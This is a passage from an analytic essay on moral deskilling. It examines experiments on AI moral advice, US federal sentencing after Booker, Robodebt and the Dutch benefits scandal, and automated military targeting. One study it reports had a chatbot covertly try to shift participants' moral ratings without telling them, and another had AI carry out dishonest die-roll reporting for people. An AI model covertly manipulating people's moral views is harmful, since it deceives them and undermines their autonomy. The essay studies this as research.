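Noticing an exceptional case seems more like navigating than flying by hand. The pilots who lost their place did so because they didn't go back to the chart to check what should happen next. An officer makes a similar mistake if she sees a missed deadline and doesn't open the file to find out why. Nothing on her screen looks wrong, just as nothing prompted the pilots to check the chart. Pilots who had been away from flying also seemed to lose more of their skill at collecting information than at planning, which fits this comparison.

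The instrument faults are a less exact parallel. Nearly all the pilots noticed them, but this may not show that the ability to notice lasts well. A faulty instrument gives strange readings, whereas the hospital file does not look odd, and people who know they are in a simulator probably expect something to go wrong. The faults are more relevant to files that do look odd, such as the file of the punctual claimant who suddenly goes silent. An officer might still sense that something is wrong with such a file but fail to investigate, like the pilots who did not check the other altimeters.

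Colonoscopy also resembles the officer's work because doctors search through a great deal of normal tissue for something that usually isn't there. But doctors know what an adenoma looks like, whereas the officer cannot know in advance which fact will make a case exceptional. Budzyń and colleagues left sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas, out of their main measure. When Levartovsky and Kopylov raised this omission in another published letter, Budzyń and colleagues agreed that these growths take more mental effort to detect and that deskilling might affect their detection more. Nobody had tested this, but if they are right, a study that counts only typical cases could underestimate the loss of skill in unusual ones.

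The ability to judge an exceptional case may last longer than the ability to notice one. Casner and colleagues attribute the persistence of hand-flying skills to earlier practice that had made them automatic, and most people have practiced weighing excuses since childhood. The soldiers in Afghanistan who never considered shooting the girl may have been relying on something they had learned just as thoroughly. This is only an analogy, since flying by hand and refusing to kill a child have little else in common.

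The experiments on effort suggest that an officer could also get worse at handling exceptional cases soon after a computer arrives, before she has had time to forget anything. She might stop reading letters because she assumes the computer has already found what matters, or give up on a difficult file sooner than she used to. An agency that tests its officers with the computer off should therefore do so after a month as well as after several years. An officer who does badly after a month has probably stopped trying as hard, while one who does well at first but badly ten years later has more likely lost the skill.

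## Experiments on moral judgment with AI advice

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people change their answers to moral questions when a chatbot gives them advice, and some experiments suggest that people defer to the chatbot. The experiments don't show whether people lose moral skill, because they don't test how well people judge new cases once the advice is gone.

### Contradictory advice about a runaway trolley

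Much of the later work builds on an experiment that Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) reported in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. Two weeks after ChatGPT came out in 2022, they asked it several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. They kept three of each and showed each participant one, together with a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop the trolley by pushing a large stranger into its path. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

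Participants who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it than those who read an argument against it. The effect was about the same whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", though in the bridge version the advice attributed to ChatGPT may have had slightly less influence.

80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments participants said they would have made alone still tended to match the advice they had read. The researchers had assigned that advice at random, so many participants must have been wrong about its influence. A benefits officer who says her computer's recommendations don't sway her could easily be wrong too.

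The experiment probably overstates the influence of the advice. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but, as planned in advance, analysed only the 767 who correctly identified their adviser and the advice. People who remember advice have presumably paid more attention to it. There was also no group that answered without advice, so we can't tell how far each argument moved people from what they would otherwise have thought.

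*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice affected their decisions about as much as an expert's did, although decisions based on negative emotions were harder to shift. Wolff's dissertation describes four studies that found no meaningful difference in persuasiveness between AI and human advisers.

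In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 130 people judged both trolley cases and then read ChatGPT's arguments against their own answers. About a third reversed their judgment in each case. People who were unsure of their answer were more likely to change it, but general trust in AI made no clear difference. Everyone read a counterargument, so some people may have changed their minds simply because they were answering a second time.

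### Selling a laptop to an uncle

Landes and colleagues used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others instead of dilemmas few people ever face, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

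In the first of three studies, 189 people in the UK read six of these dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by the language model GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. The supposed source made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (58 out of 100, against 51 for the AI). The researchers had not preregistered the study, and one of this size could miss a difference of several points, but the result agrees with the trolley experiments.

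The second study was preregistered and tested whether an adviser's record matters. 490 people gave their own answer to a dilemma about either the laptop or a used car. They then tried out an adviser called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o instructed to be either very useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version what to do about teammates who were not doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful version 38 on average and the useless one −33.

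Both versions then gave the same advice about the original dilemma, and participants answered it again. Answers after selfish and generous advice differed by about 24 points among people who had used the good adviser and about 29 points among those who had used the bad one, which had just recommended interpretive dance. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, so the bad adviser was apparently no less persuasive about the laptop.

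These gaps are probably larger than they would be for most everyday dilemmas. In the first study, AI advice made a significant difference in only three of the six dilemmas, and Landes and colleagues chose two of those three for the second study.

The third study, also preregistered, varied the reasons given for the advice. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI, gave their own answer to one of the same two dilemmas, and then read a recommendation to choose the selfish option. One group read sensible reasons, such as that the extra $100 could pay for future purchases. Another read a neutral restatement of the facts, to keep the length similar. The third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

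People who read the recommendation without reasons moved about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding sensible reasons did not move people significantly further. People who read the absurd reasons moved about 7 points the other way, towards keeping the promise. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backfire effect and advise caution about it. They conclude that people defer to moral advice if it "seems good enough", and stop when they notice something obviously wrong with it.

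This reading is plausible, but participants may still have been responding to a reason. The main reason to sell the laptop online is the extra $100, which they already knew about from the dilemma, and a bare recommendation may have led them to give the money more weight. The sensible reasons may also have been too weak to add much, since participants in the first study had rated the quality of the selfish advice at only 39 out of 100. Reasons that contain new information might have more effect, but the laptop study did not test them. For example, a computer could tell the benefits officer that there was a hospital letter in the file, which could properly change her mind.

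The influence was also modest. A shift of 7 points on a 100-point scale leaves most people on the side they started on, and Landes and colleagues describe the persuasion as far from overriding.

### Whether reasons make advice more persuasive

In *Justification optional* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl also found that participants accepted advice about a moral dilemma no more readily when it came with an argument. The same was true when they thought the adviser was human. The researchers suggest that people may welcome advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, the problem is older than chatbots, which only make such advice easier to get.

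A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people often went along with a group that gave wrong answers. The 165 participants in Moscow judged 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. A control group answered without any influence. A second group answered on a video call with six other people, who were secretly working for the researchers. A third group heard answers from what they believed was an AI system but was actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice. A fourth group heard the same supposed AI add a sentence or two of moral reasoning to its answers. In 12 of the dilemmas, the group or the supposed AI chose an answer that most people would consider wrong.

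The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human group did, and clearly more than the AI that gave only answers. In interviews, some people who had heard only answers called the AI a "soulless machine" or assumed it needed more training.

The measure of conformity is hard to interpret, however. Venerina and colleagues measured conformity by how close participants' answers were to "predicted" ones, but they also say the predicted answers came from the control group, who had nobody to conform to. The groups were small, at around 40 people each, so this experiment is weaker evidence about reasons than the two larger ones.

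The results may still be compatible. The laptop seller could reasonably choose either option, and a person who is torn may be swayed by advice alone. The AI in Moscow recommended things that most people reject, and persuading them may take an argument. The hospital case is more like the Moscow one. An officer who has read the letter might ignore a bare "stop payment" as an obvious mistake, but hesitate if the computer added that fairness requires the same deadline for everyone.

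Participants in Moscow also wrote down their answers privately. In the human group, which met on a video call, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the same person wrote, compared with under 3% in either AI group. Venerina and colleagues take this to mean that an AI's reasons changed people's minds, while people in the human group often changed only what they said. The claim about AI goes too far. People had little motive to hide their opinion from a machine, so the matching answers show that they were sincere at the time, but not that the change would last.

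People seem to care about reasons when they choose an adviser. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people compared three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. The most popular, with 40% of choices, appealed to the value that the participant ranked higher but recommended the opposite of what that value would normally favour. Participants were warier of letting an adviser act for them than of consulting one about a new task, rejecting all three in 38% of choices compared with 12%. An official whose agency has already installed the software can't reject it as these participants could.

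### Two weeks after a five-minute chat

Most of these experiments measured people's judgments within minutes of the advice. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight incidents on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. After rating an incident, each person talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the incidents, the chatbot discussed the incident and tried to change the person's rating without telling them. For the other four, it talked about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated the incidents again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

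| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues say that the effects lasted and grew stronger, but the growth was not statistically significant, and it is unclear how much of the effect lasted. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so it nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to become more moderate the second time even without advice.

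Teng and colleagues checked whether the ratings were just drifting towards the middle by looking separately at the high and low ratings of incidents the chatbot had not discussed. These ratings had not changed immediately after the chat, so drift alone did not explain the short-term effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings fell on their own, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed roughly the same. This narrowed the gap between the two, and Teng and colleagues do not report whether any gap remained at the end.

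Even the short-term effect may not be due to the chatbot's arguments. Talking about an incident for five minutes might make anyone's view of it more moderate, and the comparison chats were about other topics. A better comparison would have been a chatbot that discussed the same incident without trying to change the rating.

The follow-up is the closest any of these experiments came to testing moral judgment after AI help had ended. But participants rated the same eight incidents, so it measured whether their opinions had lasted. Someone who has become more lenient about a manager promoting a relative may still judge unfamiliar cases as well as before. The word "values" in the title also seems too strong, since the chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the same behaviour.

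### From influence to a loss of skill

The advice experiments offer some support for the argument that delegation deprives officials of practice. People who accept a recommendation once it seems good enough are probably not weighing the reasons themselves, and an officer who did that all day would get little practice in judging. But in the second and third laptop studies, everyone had to reach an answer before seeing the advice, so they did practise. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether anyone's own judgment got worse.

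People can change their answers without their judgment getting worse. The generous advice about the laptop made people more inclined to keep a promise, which many would call an improvement. Philosophers still disagree about the bridge case, so a reversal there can't count as an error. To measure a decline, researchers would need cases in which some answers are clearly wrong, such as stopping the hospitalized woman's payment.

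The experiments also don't test the part of moral skill that seems most likely to fade, which is discovering the important facts. Every participant received a short description containing all of them, so nobody had to find out that the laptop's owner had made a promise. The officer, by contrast, may never open the letter that contains the fact she needs.

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* found very little evidence of moral decline. It covers 937 papers, selected because they report or propose some kind of harm, so a study showing that technology had damaged people's moral abilities should have turned up. Of the 584 empirical papers, only 21 were about AI. On moral deskilling, the reviewers found mostly conceptual and narrative reviews. The one empirical result they mention there is a 2023 classroom study that found a modest link between AI and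 students' development, a much broader outcome than moral skill. Their search ended in August 2025, before the 2026 experiments came out, but those measured influence, not loss of skill.

Researchers have let people use a chatbot to solve fraction problems, then taken it away without warning. Nobody appears to have published the same kind of experiment on moral sensitivity, the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral issue. The lack of evidence for moral deskilling therefore doesn't show that this ability survives.

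A cheating experiment proposed by Humanising Machine Intelligence would have begun to test the causes of moral deskilling in the laboratory. The researchers wrote that AI was too new and too powerful for them to wait for a long-term study. Seth Lazar, who led the project, recalls in the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that it began in 2019 with a small grant. His laboratory, MINT, gives the amount as $234,000 on its page *Templeton World Charity Foundation*, where it mentions a philosophy paper by Nick Schuster but no experiment. No results of the cheating experiment appear to have been published in the seven years since the project began.

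In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan describes experiments with tasks such as reporting a die roll, where people could earn more by reporting a higher number than they had seen. Only 5% of people cheated when they did the task themselves. When they handed the reporting to an AI by giving it a goal, such as maximising profit, dishonesty rose to 88%, according to Scientific American. Because this happened while people were delegating, we can't tell from it whether they would be more dishonest, or worse at recognising dishonesty, the next time they did the task alone. They probably knew that cheating was wrong and found it easier to let a machine do it.

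The closest available measure of moral sensitivity comes from *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 science and engineering students discussed a new technology in groups that included several AI participants, each with a different ethical outlook. Over about 75 minutes, the students listed the people whom the technology might affect, wrote reviews from the point of view of some of them, and looked for problems and solutions. Their ethical sensitivity increased. The other students in the group may explain some of the increase, but listing who might be affected is also practice in noticing, which the advice experiments did not involve. However, the AI participants were meant to make the students think, while the software in the benefits office spares the officer from having to, so she can't expect the same improvement.

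## Officials and judges whose discretion was removed

The experience of US federal judges is much closer to the benefits officer's ten years at a screen than any laboratory volunteer's is. In November 1987 they began sentencing under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines, a rulebook that left them very little discretion. In January 2005 the Supreme Court made the Guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*, giving the judges back much of the discretion they had lost. No computer took over their work, and they still met the people they sentenced, but their records show what people do when they get discretion back after seventeen years.

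### Sentencing by points

Before the guidelines, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) describes a 1974 study in which judges read identical reports on the same defendants, and one judge gave a defendant three years while another gave the same defendant twenty. In a discussion among five judges, published as *Federal Sentencing Under "Advisory" Guidelines* (Adelman, Gertner and colleagues, 2006), Gerard Lynch, a judge in Manhattan, recalls that a different judge used to take guilty pleas there each week. Defendants queued out of the door to plead guilty when some judges were on duty, and nobody pleaded guilty when others were.

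Congress responded by setting up a commission to write sentencing guidelines. Under these, a judge placed the crime on a scale of 43 levels, on which trespass started at 4 and kidnapping at 32. She then adjusted the level for facts such as the use of a gun or the amount of money lost, and put the defendant in one of six categories based on past convictions. The level and category together determined a narrow range of sentences. A range that started at ten years, for example, could go no higher than twelve and a half.

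Judges could depart from the range if a case had a feature the commission had not adequately considered, but they had to justify this to an appeal court, and appeal courts read the exceptions narrowly. Nancy Gertner, then a judge in Boston, said in the judges' discussion that her appeal court allowed a shorter sentence on family grounds only if the defendant was irreplaceable at home. A single mother did not qualify, because so many of the women being sentenced were single mothers.

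Gregory Presnell, a judge in Florida, described mothers who came to court in tears, blamed themselves for what their sons had done, and asked him for mercy. He had to tell them that "mercy is not a concept I am allowed to consider". Like the officer who sees that the woman was in hospital but may not waive the deadline, he had lost his authority but could still see how he would have used it.

Some of the lost discretion went to prosecutors, much as discretion over Dutch student grants went to programmers. In *The Arc of the Pendulum*, Stith (2008) argues that the guidelines gave prosecutors great power over defendants, because prosecutors could threaten to apply the severe rules in full. Ten years earlier, she and José Cabranes had made a wider case against the guidelines in their book *Fear of Judging*. Critics cite that book, among other works, when they complain that the guidelines treated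 very different offenders alike.

The Supreme Court ended the binding system in *Booker* because judges had been lengthening sentences on the basis of facts that no jury had found, which violated the right to a jury trial. The court kept the guidelines but let judges depart from them. After *Gall* and *Kimbrough* in December 2007, appeal courts could no longer presume that a sentence outside the range was unreasonable, and judges could depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the commission's policy.

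### How much depended on the judge

A judge who gives long sentences may be getting worse criminals, so it is hard to tell how much a sentence depends on the judge. Yang therefore studied courthouses that assign cases to judges at random. Over many cases, judges in the same courthouse should see much the same mix of defendants, so any lasting difference between their sentences comes from the judges or from how other people respond to them. She checked that judges in the same courthouse saw defendants of similar age, sex, race, education and family size, and dropped the courthouses where they did not. This left 270,334 cases from 163 courthouses between 2000 and 2009.

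She then estimated how much judges in the same courthouse differed. In the table, a "harsh" judge is one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average, or harsher than about five out of six colleagues, and a "lenient" judge is one standard deviation more lenient than the average. A mandatory minimum is the lowest sentence that Congress has set by law for certain crimes, and *Booker* left these minimums in force. The last column excludes departures that prosecutors requested for defendants who had helped them.

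| Period | Extra months from a harsh judge | Extra months, leaving out mandatory minimums | Extra chance of going below the range with a lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 to April 2003, guidelines binding | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 to January 2005, departures made harder | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 points |
| January 2005 to November 2007, after *Booker* | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 points |
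| December 2007 to September 2009, after *Gall* and *Kimbrough* | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 points |

A harsh judge added 2.6 months to a sentence at the start of the period and 5.3 months at the end. Yang reports this as a doubling of the differences between judges since the guidelines became advisory, but about half of the increase came before *Booker*, during the twenty months when Congress had made departures especially difficult. Greater discretion can't explain that half, because judges had less discretion in those months. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the differences were about as large in that period as they were after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*.

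The last column is better evidence that discretion mattered. Judges differed least in how often they sentenced below the range when Congress restricted departures, and most after the Supreme Court removed nearly all the restrictions. Departures also became more common straight away. *Free at Last?* (Yang, 2015) finds that white defendants became over 11 percentage points more likely to get a below-range sentence that the prosecutor hadn't requested when *Booker* was decided.

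This quick response suggests that the judges had mainly lacked permission. If they had forgotten how to find reasons for a shorter sentence, they would presumably have needed time to relearn it. But some of the jump may only be a change of label. Judge Lynch points out that in a borderline case a judge can often reach the same sentence in two ways. She can read a rule generously, which lowers the range and makes her sentence count as following the guidelines, or she can read it strictly and go below the range, which counts as a departure. Judges may therefore have been practising their judgment all along through the calculation, like the benefits officer who enters an earlier date of receipt, and started to do so openly after *Booker*, when they had less need for generous readings.

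The guidelines restricted what judges could do about a defendant's circumstances, but judges still saw the defendants and heard from their lawyers, unlike someone who sees only a date on a screen. Sentencing is therefore a weak test of whether people stop noticing such circumstances, but a better test of whether they lose the habit of acting on what they notice. The judges may still have become slightly worse at noticing. Lynn Adelman, a judge in Wisconsin, says that hearings under the binding guidelines were about how many points to give, and seldom about what sort of person the defendant was or why he had offended.

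### Judges who never worked under binding rules

By 2009, judges who had joined the bench after *Booker* were working alongside judges who had spent years under the binding guidelines. Yang compared the two groups within the same courthouses. The newer judges were 4.6 percentage points more likely to sentence below the guideline range on their own initiative. They were also 2.4 points more likely to sentence above it, a big difference given that only about 5% of all sentences were above the range. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the newer judges were 7.1 points more likely to go below the range but about as likely to go above it. The two groups' average sentence lengths did not clearly differ.

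How often judges depart from a rule is a poor measure of their skill. The judges who had spent years applying binding rules kept closer to them once they no longer had to, which looks like deskilling. But the newer judges departed more often, and they had no experience of discretionary federal sentencing either. If judges learn to recognise a badly fitting rule by deciding cases with discretion, the newer judges should have been no better at it than their colleagues, and perhaps worse.

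Many of the older judges may also have had no skill to lose. Gertner said in 2006 that most judges then serving had never sentenced anyone before the guidelines and had learned to define fairness by them. Any problem they had would be closer to never-skilling, meaning they never acquired the skill, than to deskilling.

Habit is a simpler explanation for the difference between the groups. Judge Lynch thinks judges stay near the guidelines because of anchoring, the tendency of a suggested number to pull people's estimates towards it. He describes an experiment in which people said what they would pay for a bottle of wine. With no suggested price, the average was $10. When the researchers said they were thinking of charging $50, people offered $20, and when they mentioned $5, people offered about $6 or $7.50. Judges are in a similar position when they have to choose a sentence in months, because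 the guidelines include a suggested number.

The newer judges saw this number as well, because sentencing still had to begin with the guidelines calculation. If anchoring explains why newer judges departed more from the guidelines, the number must have a stronger influence on judges who have followed them for years. Yang suggests something similar when she writes that experienced judges had become "acculturated" to the guidelines. A whole courthouse may also share the habit. Lynch and Omori cite research in *Legal Change and Sentencing Norms in the Wake of Booker* suggesting that an organisation's norms change more slowly than the law does.

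Anchoring would also help explain why sentences changed so little when judges regained discretion. In a 2014 article quoted in the Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *Judicial Discretion Lit Review*, M. W. Bennett gives it as the main reason that the length of most sentences did not change significantly. An anchored judge might see that a case is exceptional and still take only a year or two off the guideline sentence. Gertner describes a Boston case in which the defendant's mother had given birth to him at fourteen, and had injected him with heroin when he was eleven to keep him quiet. As an adult he walked into a bank with his finger in his pocket, pretending to have a gun, and stole $300. The guidelines called for ten years, and the judge, a former prosecutor, gave him seven or eight.

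### Agreement, appeals and politics

Some judges followed the guidelines because they thought they should. Richard Kopf, a judge in Nebraska, argued that the guidelines expressed what Congress wanted, and that a judge in a democracy should choose a different sentence only for a plainly better reason. He would have needed a principle that also worked for similar defendants in Wisconsin or California before reducing the Boston man's sentence. Kopf had plenty of practice at sentencing, with 240 people in 2005, more than twice as many as the average federal judge. In the statistics, though, he would look the same as a judge who could no longer recognize exceptions.

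Kopf also said he had "no confidence" in judges' ability to develop a coherent method of sentencing. He was talking about setting consistent policy for a whole country, which a single judge has never been well placed to do, so this was not an admission of deskilling. Judge Lynch agreed with him. He said that judges see the defendant and can assess his character better than Congress can, but are in a worse position to say how long sentences for drug crimes need to be in general.

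Agreement with the guidelines can't be the whole explanation. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal district judges said the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% chose the binding one. Most of them evidently valued being able to depart from the guidelines, even if they thought the recommended range was usually right.

Fear of being reversed on appeal could also have kept judges close to the guidelines. Gertner is disappointed that judges didn't use their freedom to criticise the guidelines and develop better principles, as she had expected. In *Apprendi/Booker and Anemic Appellate Review* (2021), she blames the incentives. Judges still had to calculate the guideline range first, and a mistake there was a sure way to have the sentence reversed. The safest course was to accept the strictest reading of the rules and then vary the sentence, because appeal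 courts examined that step less closely. Judges who did this learned little about interpreting the guidelines, but they were responding sensibly to their situation and may have been capable of doing more.

According to Presnell, the Department of Justice also told prosecutors to fill in a form whenever a judge gave a sentence below the range. He asked for copies of the forms about himself, and the department refused. Judges have jobs for life, so this is a milder threat than having a manager question every waiver. Lynch said that sentencing had become more painful because he had lost an excuse and could no longer tell a grieving mother that Congress had forbidden him to consider mercy. A judge who found this hard to bear had a reason unrelated to skill for keeping to the range.

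Finally, the two groups of judges might have differed before they began sentencing. President George W. Bush had appointed all the newer judges in the data. Yang compared them with the judges Bush appointed before *Booker* and concluded that the newer judges' sentencing reflected their lack of experience under binding guidelines. This check is sensible, but as she says in the later paper, it can't rule out that Bush chose more conservative judges in his second term.

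### Judges who had sentenced freely before 1987

Judges who took office before 1987 could help to separate these explanations, because only they had experience of sentencing freely. If that experience gives judges a lasting skill, they should have departed from the guidelines more than their colleagues once they had the chance. If the skill had faded under the guidelines, they should have departed about as much as their colleagues.

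The two available studies disagree. *Do Standards of Review Matter?* (Fischman and Schanzenbach, 2011) found that judges appointed before the sentencing guidelines departed from them more often and gave shorter sentences than later appointees. The difference did not depend much on how strictly appeal courts were reviewing sentences. Yang found the reverse for 2000 to 2009, with pre-guidelines judges 2.7 percentage points less likely to sentence below the guideline range. That result was no longer statistically significant when she left out mandatory minimums or departures that prosecutors had requested. It also covers the whole decade, and her estimates of how the pre-guidelines judges changed after *Booker* are too imprecise to show whether they used their new freedom more or less than other judges did.

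If Fischman and Schanzenbach are right, early practice had an effect on judges that years of binding rules did not remove. That would count against the idea that people lose judgment when they stop using it, and fit better with the idea that newcomers never acquire it. But Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest another explanation, that appeal courts constrain judges less if the judges have little respect for the system they work under. Judges who remembered sentencing without guidelines may have resented the guidelines more, and resentful judges depart from guidelines more often whether or not they judge well.

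Respect for the rules would also explain why the newest judges departed from the guidelines so readily, although they had never sentenced without them. To these judges, the guidelines had only ever been advice. Judges who started when the guidelines were law departed least, on this view because they went on treating them as law. Yang's result for the oldest judges does not fit this explanation neatly, but it is the weakest of her findings, and judges from before 1987 who were still hearing cases after 2000 may be an unusual group.

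### Racial gaps among the newer judges

Stith hoped that newly appointed judges would see beyond the narrow "frame" of the guidelines. On average the newer judges did depart from the guidelines more, but they did not treat all defendants equally. Yang found that after *Booker* the gap between the sentences of black and white defendants with similar crimes and records grew by about two months. Among judges who joined the bench after *Booker*, the gap was about 5.5 months wider than among their colleagues, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under one month to about ten.

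Being new to the job does not seem to explain the racial gap, because judges President Clinton appointed after 2000 were also fairly new and showed no such gap before or after *Booker*. When Yang allowed for the possibility that all of Bush's appointees treated black defendants differently, her estimate fell to 4.4 months and was no longer statistically significant at the usual level. She advises caution because the finding mostly concerns one president's appointees.

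Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, disagree about the overall trend. They followed cases from arrest to sentence to include the effects of charging and plea-bargaining decisions. In a passage quoted in the American Judges Association's *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (2013), they say that unexplained racial disparity persisted but had not increased. Yang repeated their analysis using only the 12 to 18 months on either side of *Booker* and got similar results. She argues that a window this short misses the changes of 2007 and nearly all the cases that newer judges decided. That seems right, so both findings can be true. But a longer window also includes more of the other changes taking place, including changes in prosecutors' behaviour. Yang found that after *Booker* black defendants became more likely to face a mandatory minimum higher than the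 sentence the guidelines recommended.

A wider gap could in principle reflect better judgment, because judges may use discretion to fit sentences to the risk of reoffending, as Yang points out. She cites research in which black offenders were about 3.2 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white offenders with similar records, but leaves open whether this justifies any of the gap. This research would be a poor defence of the newer judges, because a small difference between groups is very weak evidence about an individual defendant. Discretion is supposed to let judges respond to facts about the defendant that the rules leave out, and race is not one of those facts.

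None of these studies measured whether judges departed in the right cases. The best evidence is informal. Gertner looked at departures in her own court after *Booker* and found they mostly made sense. For example, a judge might take eight months off the sentence of a man who had already spent eight months in immigration custody and was about to be deported. To find out whether experienced judges recognised such cases more reliably than new ones, researchers would need independent reviewers to pick out the exceptions, as in the test for the benefits office.

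### Dutch parents and Australian debts

The two best-known failures of recent benefits administration seem at first to involve officials who could no longer recognise hardship. One was in the Netherlands, where the tax authority ordered thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. A parent who had left a small part of the nursery's fee unpaid could have to repay the whole year's benefit. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee of inquiry concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

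The committee criticised parliament for passing a harsh law that left too little room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding the harsh reading, rather than blaming dull-witted officials. Officials who thought they had no choice could point to rulings of the Council of State, the highest court for such cases. In October 2019 the council changed its position and accepted that the tax authority could reduce a repayment that was out of proportion to the mistake. Until then, an official who saw that a family was about to lose its home over a minor error was in much the same position as Judge Presnell.

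In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits department, wrote a memo about a group of parents whose payments the department had stopped. She said the department had treated them wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied much more on a computer. The computer took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. If a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, the computer would record an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she had earned nothing, so she would appear to owe money. Officers had previously checked such discrepancies with employers,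 but under Robodebt it was largely up to the person who had claimed benefits to prove that the calculation was wrong.

Any officer who understood the calculation could see the flaw in it, and several people did. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. It had heard that government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the debts, told the head of her department in early 2017 that the scheme was treating people wrongly. Members of an appeal tribunal also ruled against debts based on averaging. An appeal against those rulings might have settled the question, but the department did not appeal and kept raising debts in the same way.

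In both countries, some officials noticed what was wrong and could explain it, but either the rules stopped them from acting or their superiors ignored them. More practice at judging cases would not have helped Palmen or Taylor. A hardship clause might have helped the Dutch officials, but in Australia the law already supported the claimants.

These cases are weaker evidence about the other officials in the two agencies. Inquiries look for people who were responsible and people who gave warnings, and they seldom hear from officials who processed hundreds of files and never felt anything was wrong. Some of these officials may not have seen the hardship, but nobody tested them before the schemes began, so we cannot tell whether they had lost a skill.

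## Soldiers, distance and automated targeting

Vallor developed the idea of moral deskilling with soldiers in mind. If any profession can learn moral judgment only on the job, it should be soldiering, because hardly anyone has to decide outside work whether to shoot somebody. A benefits officer who loses practice at work, by contrast, can still weigh excuses with her children and friends. Hovd replies that soldiers bring much of their moral judgment with them from civilian life.

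### What only war can teach

Vallor thinks soldiers need courage, honour and compassion for reasons that go beyond obeying the law. A society that expects its soldiers to fight honourably keeps them inside its moral community. This gives soldiers a reason to spare civilians, and sometimes each other. It also helps them live with what they have done, and lets the public welcome them home. Vallor contrasts American veterans of the Second World War, who were welcomed with parades, with Vietnam veterans, who came home to a largely indifferent and often hostile country. She says that where armed forces have abandoned such ideals, as in Rwanda and Srebrenica, distrust and fear often last for generations.

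In the later paper that Hovd quotes, Vallor argues that soldiers can acquire these virtues only in war, and that without this experience words like "courage" and "discipline" are little more than slogans. If machines do the fighting, soldiers will not get that experience. The people supervising the machines will then be poorly equipped to tell when one is about to do something terrible, and eventually there will be no veterans for them to ask.

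Vallor argues that soldiers would lose practice in deciding when to use lethal force even if machines decided well. For the sake of argument, she supposes that the roboticist Ron Arkin is right that robots will one day make these decisions with fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers, and without anger or fear.

Soldiers could lose moral skill even if people went on firing the weapons. Vallor describes an algorithm from West Point, the US Army's academy, that ranks the members of a terrorist network as targets and tends to place mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. She asks what moral skill officers would still need if they also let software decide whether to kill or capture the person, when to do it and with what weapon. Their job might only be to pass the decision accurately down the chain of command.

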